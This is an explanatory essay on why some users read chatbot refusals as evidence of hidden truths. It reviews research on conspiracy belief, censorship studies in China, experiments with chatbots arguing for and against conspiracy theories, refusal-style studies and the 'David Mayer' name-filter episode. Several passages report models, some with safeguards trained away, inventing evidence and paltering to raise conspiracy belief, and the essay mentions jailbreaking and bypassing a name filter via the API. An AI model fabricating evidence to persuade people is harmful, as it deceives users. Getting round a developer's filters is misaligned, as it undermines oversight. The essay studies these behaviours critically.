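The experiments on censorship measured a brief reaction to a single ban, but some people hold a more lasting belief that suppression is a sign of truth. The political scientist Michael Barkun describes this belief in *A Culture of Conspiracy* (2003). He calls claims "stigmatized knowledge" when people regard them as established although universities, medical bodies and other recognised authorities reject or ignore them. Examples include lost ancient wisdom, folk remedies, and claims that the authorities supposedly know to be true and hide from the public.

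Barkun argues that this last category, suppressed knowledge, tends to absorb the others. A believer who wonders why doctors reject a remedy can conclude that they know it works and are protecting their income. The believer then treats the rejection as evidence for the remedy rather than against it.

The suppressed-truth belief applies this idea to a machine. Users who hold it take a refusal as a sign of a secret, a confession as the secret itself, and a denial as a sign that the developer has regained control. If the company later changes the model so that it stops confessing, they see that as a cover-up too. However, Barkun's believers usually reject official institutions as a source of knowledge, while Dana has to believe that a product of the institution she distrusts contains the truth. His account applies only if users see the model as separate from the company, like an archive stolen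 from it.

Probability theory shows what is wrong with counting every reply as confirmation. Suppose that Dana gives her claim a probability of 10 per cent, and expects a "yes" with probability 0.4, a refusal with 0.4 and a "no" with 0.2. Her beliefs after each possible reply, weighted by these probabilities, must average 10 per cent. If a "yes" would raise her belief to 13 per cent and a refusal to 10.5, a "no" would have to lower it to 3:

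0.4 × 13 + 0.4 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 10

If she would treat the "no" as a cover-up and stay at 10 per cent or more, the average would be above 10 per cent. She would then know before asking that the conversation would make her more suspicious, whatever the chatbot replied. So she should either hold the higher belief already or admit that the replies are not evidence.

People who reason this way are not always careless. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, cites research in which people with contrarian views ran workshops on gathering and evaluating data, and some people who doubted that climate change is a serious problem knew more than others about how it works. Porter argues that nobody can check everything, so people look for signs that a source has ability, goodwill and integrity. Someone who wants to mislead them can fake these signs, for example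 by warning of hidden dangers and claiming a special devotion to truth.

Porter argues that once people trust such a source, checking its claims one by one will be ineffective and may even do harm. He recommends "trust undercutting", which targets the reasons for trusting the source. His argument is philosophical, not experimental. The experiments on chatbots that argue about conspiracy theories bear more directly on whether evidence can move such people. If Porter is right, the test with the made-up zinc mine would probably help Dana more than a denial from the company, because the result doesn't depend on the company's word.

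Porter means human manipulators, who profit from the trust they win. A developer could profit similarly by advertising its chatbot as the one that tells people what other companies hide. Users might then trust that chatbot because they distrust *other* developers. They would probably think well of the company that made it, so this would not be a reversal.

### What people turn to when they distrust the news

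Pierre divides belief in conspiracy theories into two parts. First, people mistrust authoritative accounts, which leaves them without an explanation and sends them looking for one. Second, they find and judge other explanations, and what they come to believe depends on the information around them and on ordinary biases, not on distrust alone. He cites research which found that people who believed in a conspiracy behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 spent more effort criticizing the official story than defending a coherent alternative.

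Pierre describes a survey of 500 African Americans in which more than half believed that information about AIDS was being withheld from the public. Pierre treats such beliefs partly as a response to real breaches of trust and inequalities of power. People with similar doubts about health authorities might well ask a chatbot, but the theory predicts only that they will look for another source, which could also be a website, a friend or a preacher.

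Tsfati and Cappella (2003), in *Do People Watch What They Do Not Trust?*, found that Americans who were sceptical of the mainstream media used it somewhat less and used alternatives, such as political talk radio, somewhat more. But the sceptics still got much of their news from the outlets they distrusted. People follow the news for many reasons, including habit and entertainment, and they must use chatbots for many reasons too.

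Whether this finding applies to chatbots also depends on whether sceptics see them as an alternative to mainstream news. A talk-radio host may attack newspapers every day, but a chatbot asked about current events often summarises them, and a sceptic who notices this might distrust it for the same reasons they distrust the newspapers. None of this research measured what people thought of an AI developer.

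### Censorship outside the laboratory

In the experiments on banned speeches, students could say they wanted to hear a tape by marking a questionnaire. Two studies in China examined what people did when they could find forbidden information with some effort.

Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what happened after the Chinese government blocked Instagram in September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Many people in mainland China had been using Instagram to share photographs. To keep using it, some of them obtained a virtual private network (VPN), a tool that gets around such blocks. The VPN also gave them access to other blocked sites, including Twitter, Facebook and certain Wikipedia pages, and they began to visit these too. The block therefore exposed people to political information they had not been looking for.

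The cause in this case was more an interrupted habit than the lure of a secret. For chatbots, the closest parallel would be a developer suddenly removing a popular feature, such as romantic role-play. Users who wanted it back might learn to jailbreak the chatbot or move to a model without restrictions, and then discover that they could ask about other forbidden subjects. This would require that people valued the feature and could easily get around the restriction, but not that they already distrusted the developer. A restriction that had been there from the start would not interrupt a habit and might go largely unnoticed.

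In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) followed university students in Beijing for 18 months in a field experiment that gave some of them free access to an uncensored internet. Access alone had almost no effect on how much politically sensitive information the students acquired. Nearly half of those given access never used it, and the rest spent hardly any time on foreign news sites.

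Another group of students received free access and temporary encouragement to visit foreign news sites, including rewards for answering questions about the sites' content. These students began to read uncensored news and continued after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge, political attitudes and stated intentions changed. The low demand at the start therefore did not reflect a settled dislike of such news. Many of the students may not have known what they were missing, or doubted that it was worth the trouble.

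Together with the laboratory results, this suggests that a ban attracts people when they notice it and know roughly what it covers. The students in North Carolina had come to hear a particular speech and lost the chance at the last moment, whereas the students in Beijing had grown up with a censored internet and hadn't lost any particular article. Most chatbot users are probably more like the students in Beijing. If offered an unrestricted version, many would still ask it for recipes and help with their essays.

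The effect of encouragement suggests how belief in a suppressed truth could still spread. A friend or an online forum that shows people how to get a "confession" from a chatbot gives them both the idea that there is a secret and an easy way to look for it. Someone who tries it and gets a striking answer may come back for more. But the foreign news sites in the experiment had reporters who had gathered the information, unlike a chatbot that answers a leading question.

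## Experiments on chatbots that argue for and against conspiracy theories

If people trust a chatbot because they think it reveals what powerful groups hide, they should find it especially convincing when it argues that a conspiracy theory is true. Researchers have had chatbots argue both for and against the same conspiracy theories. The two main papers measured participants' trust in AI technology, but neither measured or varied their trust in a developer, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether distrusting a developer makes people trust its model more.

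### The same chatbot on both sides

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated the theory again afterward. In three of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

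The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had jailbroken by further training, so that it almost never refused. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.7 points on average when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. But changes of 40 points or more were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory (16 per cent of participants) than when it argued for one (8 per cent). The effects also spread to conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned.

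The second experiment repeated the first with the standard GPT-4o and 814 people. Despite OpenAI's safeguards, the standard model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the altered one when instructed to. It raised belief by about 12 points when arguing for them and lowered it by about 13 when arguing against them. Neither effect differed significantly from the altered model's.

Participants also rated the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7, before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, their trust rose by 0.51 points when the model argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it.

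The chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories earned only 0.14 points more trust than the one that argued against them, and agreement with participants is a simpler explanation than the chatbot seeming to reveal a secret. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued for those theories was partly agreeing with them. They also rated it as more collaborative than the opposing chatbot and said it gave them more new information. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a similar preference without any conspiracy theories. It reports average trust of 5.17 in a chatbot that agreed with participants and 4.56 in one that opposed them. A balanced chatbot scored 5.49, so agreement is not the only way to gain trust.

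Most of the rise in trust also occurred when the chatbot defended the accepted account, which is what a suspicious user would expect a company's product to do. It is unclear how much of the rise came just from having a conversation, because every participant talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Costello and colleagues also report the difference between the two sides inconsistently. An analysis that pools all four experiments and excludes conversations in which the model ignored its instructions shows slightly *higher* trust after arguments against the theory.

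### Whether removing safeguards makes a model franker

The altered GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations in which its instructions told it to, and against the theory in 98 per cent of the others. People who hold the suppressed-truth belief expect a model to be more truthful once someone has removed its developer's restrictions. If they were right, the model should have leaned towards the side OpenAI had been suppressing, and it did not. The experiment did not examine which side it would have taken without instructions, but people who jailbreak a chatbot also give it instructions, and often make clear what they hope to hear.

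Costello and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the models' claims. One AI system extracted factual claims from the conversations, and another, which can search the web, scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The table shows the average scores for claims that supported the side the model was arguing.

| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards trained away | 65.0 | 77.2 |
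| Standard GPT-4o | 67.5 | 87.0 |

The altered model's accuracy was 2.5 points lower when it promoted a theory and 9.8 points lower when it argued against one. If the safeguards had mainly suppressed truths, removing them should have raised at least one of these scores.

These comparisons are between separate studies whose participants chose different theories. Both models were also instructed to persuade, so the results don't show how accurately either would answer a neutral question. The altered model's additional training may have reduced its accuracy for reasons unrelated to safeguards. A believer could also object that a fact-checker that relies on the web will mark a successfully hidden truth as false. This is a fair objection to the scores for promoting a theory, but it does less to explain why the altered model became so much less accurate when it defended the accepted account, for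 which there is plenty of published evidence.

DeepSeek-R1 contained accurate answers that its developer had blocked, and outside groups recovered them, but GPT-4o does not seem to have had any such blocked facts about popular conspiracy theories.

Even accurate claims can mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the altered model still raised belief in the theory by 10.7 points, and the standard model by 11.5. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Dana's chatbot could do the same by telling her about other companies that had sold personal data. She could confirm every example and still learn nothing about whether this company sells its chat logs.

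### Accurate claims, newer models and corrections

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When its instructions also told it to promote the theory, it failed in 14.8 per cent of conversations. It often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 per cent of the effect that the standard model had without the accuracy rule. The rule didn't noticeably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories, presumably because it had enough true material for them.

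The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four leading models with their ordinary safeguards in place. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
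| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Participants don't seem to have noticed many of the false claims. Grok made false claims twice as often as Claude and changed beliefs almost as much. Costello and colleagues suggest that people respond to anything that looks like a fact because they can't check it during the conversation.

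GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow its instructions to promote the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and openly refused in 15.6 per cent. Belief fell by about as much as when GPT-4o was meant to argue against a theory. A participant with a strong suppressed-truth belief might have seen GPT-5.2's arguments as censorship by the company and become more confident in the theory, but this can't have been the usual reaction. However, participants didn't know about the instructions, so most of them saw only a chatbot that disagreed and gave its reasons, which is different from seeing it refuse.

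This experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of participants who would probably post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, the share rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If the same is true of chatbots' "confessions", some users will believe one without posting it, and those who do post will be an unusually confident minority.

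Everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory then read a notice saying that the chatbot might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Participants accepted corrections from an AI just after learning that another AI had probably misled them. On the whole, they did not trust the first chatbot and dismiss the second one's corrections as a cover-up. But they had initially been unsure about their theory, and the correction came within minutes. Dana has suspected her chatbot's developer for much longer and might react differently.

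### Facts and the person's trust in AI

A second paper, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), examined why chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Its two experiments involved 2,193 American believers, whose confidence in their own theory averaged above 80 out of 100.

In the first experiment, an ordinary conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Telling the model to inform rather than persuade, halving the length of its replies, and presenting the conversation as a debate each made no detectable difference. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was making the model persuade without evidence or reasoning, which lowered belief by just 3.8 points. In that version, the model still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. It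 made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on rapport built over several exchanges.

This suggests that a bare "yes" like the one Dana received would do little to convince most people, since it contains no facts. A chatbot that also named a buyer, a price and a date would probably be far more convincing, even if it had made them up.

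Trust in AI mattered, but less than the facts did. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined their second experiment with two earlier ones, which gave them 2,594 participants who had rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 before the conversation. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 2.1 more points of belief change. The table shows the conversation's estimated effect compared with a chat about an unrelated subject.

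| Trust in AI | Fall in belief caused by the conversation |
|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation below average) | 10.7 |
| Average | 14.1 |
| High (one standard deviation above average) | 17.4 |

In the newest experiment alone, the link with trust was weaker and could have been due to chance. The researchers also did not assign trust at random, so something else about more trusting people may explain why they changed their minds more.

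In the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were persuaded more by the chatbot, both when it argued for a conspiracy theory and when it argued against one. Frequent users of AI were persuaded less than others, perhaps because they had learned to be careful.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a reversal would affect persuasion. A full-point rise in someone's trust in AI on the seven-point scale would be a large effect for bad news about a developer. If trust has a causal effect of the size estimated here, that rise would make a conversation change the person's belief by about 2 more points out of 100. Removing the facts made a difference of about 7 points. The risk to a distrustful user therefore comes mainly from what the chatbot says, whether or not distrust of the company has made it seem more honest.

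However, the estimate could be too low for someone like Dana. The survey item is about "new AI technologies like ChatGPT", and she might give them a low rating because she dislikes OpenAI, yet fully believe anything that looks like a leak. Her answer would then place her among people with little trust in AI and would not show her trust in apparent leaks, which is the kind that matters in her case.

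All these results also come from short conversations about one subject that the researchers had brought up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people used an assistant for two months, and it sometimes argued for one side of the debate on universal basic income. Their views hardly changed. Effects of 10 or 20 points in an experiment may not carry over to everyday use.

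### Telling people who is behind the chatbot

In one version of the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, participants were told in advance that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. Belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the usual 10.9. This is weak evidence that people don't care what a chatbot is trying to do, because the same notice assured them that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". With 132 people in the group, the experiment could also reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so the results don't rule out that the disclosure cut the effect by half.

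Showing people a chatbot's instructions cut its influence by about half in one experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that promoted a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without disclosure, it moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100. A label identifying it as an AI made no difference, since nearly everyone already knew. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an order to hide its goal of persuading them. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They also felt colder towards the chatbot and were more in favour of penalties for the campaign.

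This is one of the more relevant results for the reversal, although a campaign, not a developer, was behind the chatbot. Participants believed the chatbot less after learning that someone had given it secret orders, much as Dana suspects her company has done. Unlike Dana, though, they saw it follow its orders. Someone who sees the same instructions and then watches the chatbot break them might believe it more.

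The closest thing to an experiment on distrust of a developer is about party politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before ChatGPT tried to change their minds, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read this and true information about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had donated to Democrats, and Democrats learned that he had given a million dollars to President Trump's inaugural fund. They also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

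The warning about training data reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23 per cent, and the version with Altman reduced it by 28 per cent. That version also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally. A warning that AI systems can be biased, with no direction specified, had no detectable effect.

These results point towards ordinary trust transfer and away from the reversal, but Altman's part in them is uncertain. The difference between 23 and 28 per cent could be chance, so the information about him may have added nothing. Disliking an executive's politics is also different from thinking that a company hides the truth. Most importantly, the warning said that the model itself was biased, so it gave participants no reason to think that a dishonest company had built an honest model.

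According to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), chatbots that checked political headlines changed people's trust in those headlines whether or not the chatbot shared the user's politics, and even when it was wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but did not make its advice less influential. A study of the reversal should therefore measure both what people think of a chatbot and whether they come to believe what it tells them.

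### The missing experiment on "uncensored" chatbots

There appears to be no published experiment in which some people are told that a chatbot is "uncensored", "unfiltered" or at odds with its developer, while others are given a neutral description of the same chatbot. It is therefore unclear whether such a label would make a chatbot seem franker or make it seem low-quality and unreliable.

The first experiment with the altered GPT-4o came close to such a test. The model's safeguards really were gone, so the researchers could have truthfully told a random half of the participants about it, but they varied which side the model argued instead. A follow-up could replace the conversation with a single written message, so that the wording stays the same whatever the label says. It would also have to give participants good or bad news about the developer, because the reversal predicts that the bad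 news itself will raise trust in the chatbot. A label could make a chatbot more convincing to everyone, including people who like the company.

The study would need about 800 people in each group to reliably detect a 3-point difference in belief between those who had read good news and those who had read bad news. This estimate is based on *Just the Facts*, in which groups of about 350 were enough to reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points.

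## How users read refusals

Dana's chatbot refused to answer before it said "yes", and she concluded from the refusal that the company was hiding something. Someone else might have thought the refusal was meant to protect the user, or that the company was worried about lawsuits. Of these readings, only Dana's treats the refusal as evidence that a damaging fact exists.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (*Beyond the Single Turn*, 2026) studied how people who use chatbots for emotional support react when a chatbot declines to continue. They surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They did not measure distrust of the developer, and interviews with six users can show that some people interpret a refusal a certain way, but not how common that interpretation is.

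Some people later came to see a refusal as protection. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT wouldn't talk to him, and said it felt like losing a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital, so he could act on the advice. Survey participants also rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably (4.07 out of 7) than the immediate effects (3.49).

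Users thought about the company more when a refusal misjudged them. One man mentioned that a single drink now tired him more than a couple had when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt that it was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another participant was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when ChatGPT told her that it couldn't break curses for her. She said that blunt refusals were "clearly different from the main system" and "corporate".

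Like Dana, she distinguished the chatbot she knew from the company that interrupted it. But she thought the company was being careless with people who needed support, not keeping a secret, and she took her questions to Gemini instead. The man with the drink lost trust in both the chatbot and the people behind it. For a reversal, the refusal would have to make the user trust the chatbot more.

### How much the form of a refusal matters

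In a much larger experiment, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (*Let Them Down Easy!*, 2025) had 480 Americans rate replies to questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes while playing either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group.

Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, one for a good purpose and one for a bad one. The chatbots covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For some participants, the chatbots answered the well-meant questions in full and refused the others, and for the rest they did the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance, so nobody had a real conversation.

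Each participant saw one refusal in each of four styles. The table shows the difference between the average rating for each style, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the rating for a full answer.

| Style | What the reply does | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and says why | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
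| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information and never mentions a refusal | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Participants rated partial compliance above every other kind of refusal on every measure, but they liked full answers more, including when they had a bad purpose for asking. The style of the reply explained 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it, while the purpose of the question explained only 0.04 per cent.

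How well the reply matched what participants expected the chatbot to share predicted satisfaction even more strongly, accounting for 73 per cent of the variation. But participants rated the match and their satisfaction in the same questionnaire, so those who were pleased with the reply may have marked both high. The comparison between styles is better evidence because the researchers decided which participants saw which style.

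The purpose participants were given changed how much a refusal lowered their satisfaction. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points when the purpose was good and by about 2.05 when it was bad. Partial compliance's small lead over explained refusals on transparency also disappeared when the purpose was bad.

That lead is odd in any case, since partial compliance is the only style that conceals the refusal. Participants had no full answer to the same question for comparison, so they could judge only how open the reply seemed. Someone who later found out that a chatbot had been vague on purpose would have evidence of concealment. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees, a regular user, said that gentle refusals were "camouflaged" and made it harder to tell what was going on. She preferred blunt ones because she could at least recognise them. An experiment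 with eight single replies can't measure a reaction that develops over repeated use.

Three of the four styles came from an earlier paper by Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), *As an AI language model, I cannot*. They ran one study of refusals due to technical limits and another of refusals due to policy. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate, and they generally liked replies that diverted them to something else. Zheng and colleagues' participants liked redirection no more than an explanation, so its appeal may depend on what the chatbot offers instead.

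Neither experiment reports a measure of whether users suspected the developer of covering something up. The closest item in Zheng and colleagues' questionnaire measured how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. Someone who suspects a secret could give a low score, but so could someone who wasn't told the rule. Frustration is no better a substitute, since people can be annoyed by a refusal they consider honest.

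### Whom a refusal blames

A refusal's wording may also affect whether people think of the company at all. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. They first recorded whether a model complied, then what reason it gave for declining, then how it phrased the refusal, such as whether it apologised.

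About 70 per cent of the refusals gave a moral reason, such as the harm the request could do. Another 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the model's rules and 1 per cent said the model was unable to comply. A refusal that cites rules places responsibility outside the model, while one that gives a moral reason presents the judgement as the model's own and blames the user.

For someone like Dana, "I'm not allowed to discuss that" probably sounds the most like censorship. A moral refusal sounds less like censorship but may make the user feel accused. The share of refusals from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that include an apology, which could soften the accusation, fell from more than 90 per cent in early 2024 to between 0 and 4 per cent in early 2026.

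Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, had already described this moral tone. The chatbot refusals she analysed tended to open with an apology and then advise users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". But both studies examined the text of refusals, not people's reactions to it, so they can't show which wording makes users suspicious. Li and colleagues also studied refusals of harmful requests, and a chatbot might refuse a question about its own company quite differently.

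### The name that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". It would start a reply, delete it and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that ChatGPT then ended the chat, and that typing the name backwards and asking it to read from right to left didn't work either.

Five threads about the name soon appeared on r/conspiracy, a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Many posters thought it referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that features in many antisemitic conspiracy theories. SiliconANGLE's *Who is David Mayer?* (2024) treated this as fact and added that Google had no trouble with the name.

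The theory did not fit well. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild", and that de Rothschild said he had not asked OpenAI to remove his name. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes another man who might explain the block, a theatre professor in Manchester who had suffered for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the professor had anything to do with the block.

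Other names that stopped ChatGPT offered better clues. 404 Media found two, those of the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) adds Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also accused Turley of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained how people could ask OpenAI to delete their data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Nobody found a clear reason for Zittrain or Faber.

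In Hood's and Turley's cases, the filter was probably there to stop the model from repeating false accusations it had invented. The suspicious users were right that OpenAI had a hidden list of names, but a user who got around the filter to ask about Turley might have been given a made-up scandal. Getting around it was not hard, since Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in the versions OpenAI offers to software developers.

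OpenAI first said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Later it said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". By 3 December, ChatGPT could say "David Mayer" again, but it still stopped responding at the other names. In April 2025, staff of the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was allowed to talk about Turley and got only the usual message.

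People explained the same filter in different ways. OpenAI first presented it as protection. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) thought the system went silent after errors that could be expensive, and on that reading it protects the company. Posters on r/conspiracy looked for a secret, while a user quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* concluded that ChatGPT would serve people with the means to control it. None of these sources measured whether people trusted the model more afterwards.

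### Why a silent block invites the belief

ChatGPT deleted its replies in front of the user, which must have looked as if somebody had stopped the model from answering. Most refusals don't give this impression, because the model declines from the start in its usual voice.

The block was also selective. A refusal that covers a whole topic proves little, but ChatGPT would discuss almost anyone except a handful of people, so it was reasonable to ask what they had in common. The selectivity showed that someone or something had singled out these names, but not why. No reason appeared on the screen, so users drew on stories they already knew. The Rothschild theory was old and familiar, and a middle name was enough to connect it to the block.

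ChatGPT also stopped at Hood's name, with the same kind of error. Journalists at Ars Technica had noticed this in mid-2023, but it seems to have caused far less speculation. The likely reason for the block was already public, because Hood's complaint had been in the news. That explanation may have prevented a conspiracy theory even though OpenAI did not provide it. The comparison is rough, since fewer people may have come across Hood's name, and he does not belong to a famous banking family.

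When The Independent asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say "David Mayer", the answer was unhelpful. It listed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" and a fault in its filters as possible causes. The filter was a separate program, so these were probably just plausible guesses.

### What developers can offer instead of silence

The simplest remedy is to give a reason. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, explained refusals scored about 1.5 points higher on transparency than direct ones, but only 0.8 higher on satisfaction. The reason should come from whichever part of the system made the decision, even if it has to be a fixed message, because an explanation generated by the model may be only a guess.

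Giving reasons can cause problems, however. "We blocked this name after a complaint" would reveal the complaint to everyone, which the person who complained may have badly wanted to avoid. A precise reason can also help someone rephrase a dangerous request. A kind excuse may be untrue. The interviewee who disliked camouflaged refusals praised Replika, a companion chatbot, for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This avoids blaming the user, but if a rule stops the chatbot from discussing the topic, a suspicious user who discovers the rule will have caught the company in a small lie.

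Another remedy is to answer only the safe part of a request. Participants liked this best, but the version Zheng and colleagues tested hides the omission. That would break the companies' published rules for model behavior, since OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both say a model should be open about declining part of a task, even if it doesn't explain why.

A developer could keep the general information and add a sentence about what is missing. This might make the response less popular, since redirection, the closest style in the experiment, scored 1.3 points lower on satisfaction than partial compliance. But redirection also gave people less of what they had asked for, which may explain the lower score. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) point out in *User preferences for large language model refusals* that refusals can affect which model people choose, which gives developers a commercial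 reason to leave the sentence out.

Published rules let users learn about a restriction before they run into it. Tang and colleagues' participants wanted this, and one compared it to informed consent before medical treatment. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, goes beyond a list of rules and explains why its Claude models should behave in certain ways. But few users will read such a long document, and it may not cover the restriction they meet. OpenAI had published the first version of its Model Spec half a year before the David Mayer episode, in May 2024, but it didn't explain the block, which came from a filter outside the model.

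A developer could also publish a general policy on filters, for instance that it blocks some names after legal complaints and will not discuss individual cases. Like the CIA's list of subjects it will neither confirm nor deny, such a policy would make a single block less suspicious and would protect the privacy of the people whose names are blocked.

Developers can also tell users when a different model has taken over. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and it told users when this happened. Here there really are two speakers, as Dana imagines, but both are the company's models and neither is an uncensored version of the other. Without a notice, a user might see the answers suddenly get worse and correctly suspect that someone was interfering.

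The notice has drawbacks too. It shows people with bad intentions which requests set off the safeguard, and it may make innocent users feel accused. It could also encourage the suppressed-truth belief, if users conclude that the stronger model has information the weaker one lacks. None of the user studies described here tested such a notice.

### When people don't believe the explanation

All these remedies depend on users believing the developer, and Dana thinks the developer lies. If it told her that her question fell under a general rule about company matters, she would probably see the rule as part of the cover-up. OpenAI's second statement about David Mayer came too late to stop the speculation, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI first cited privacy and then a mistake, which could also look like a change of story. Both explanations may be true, since a tool meant to protect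 privacy can flag the wrong name.

The best answer to this objection is that outsiders can check a published rule against what the chatbot does. During the David Mayer episode, people ran similar tests without any published rules. The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by both Zittrain and Turley, so 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there, and ChatGPT handled them normally. Ars Technica tried Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and his name caused no error either, so a defamation suit was not enough to put someone on the list. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could repeat these tests without trusting OpenAI or the journalists.

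But the tests showed only what the filter did. Techdirt accused Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, of claiming to know the reason for the blocks when he was speculating like everyone else. Edwards replied in Techdirt's comments that the reason was known, because the names were on a filter that dated from the settlement with Hood. Edwards had a good case about how the blocks worked, but Techdirt was right that nobody outside the company could say why it had added each name.

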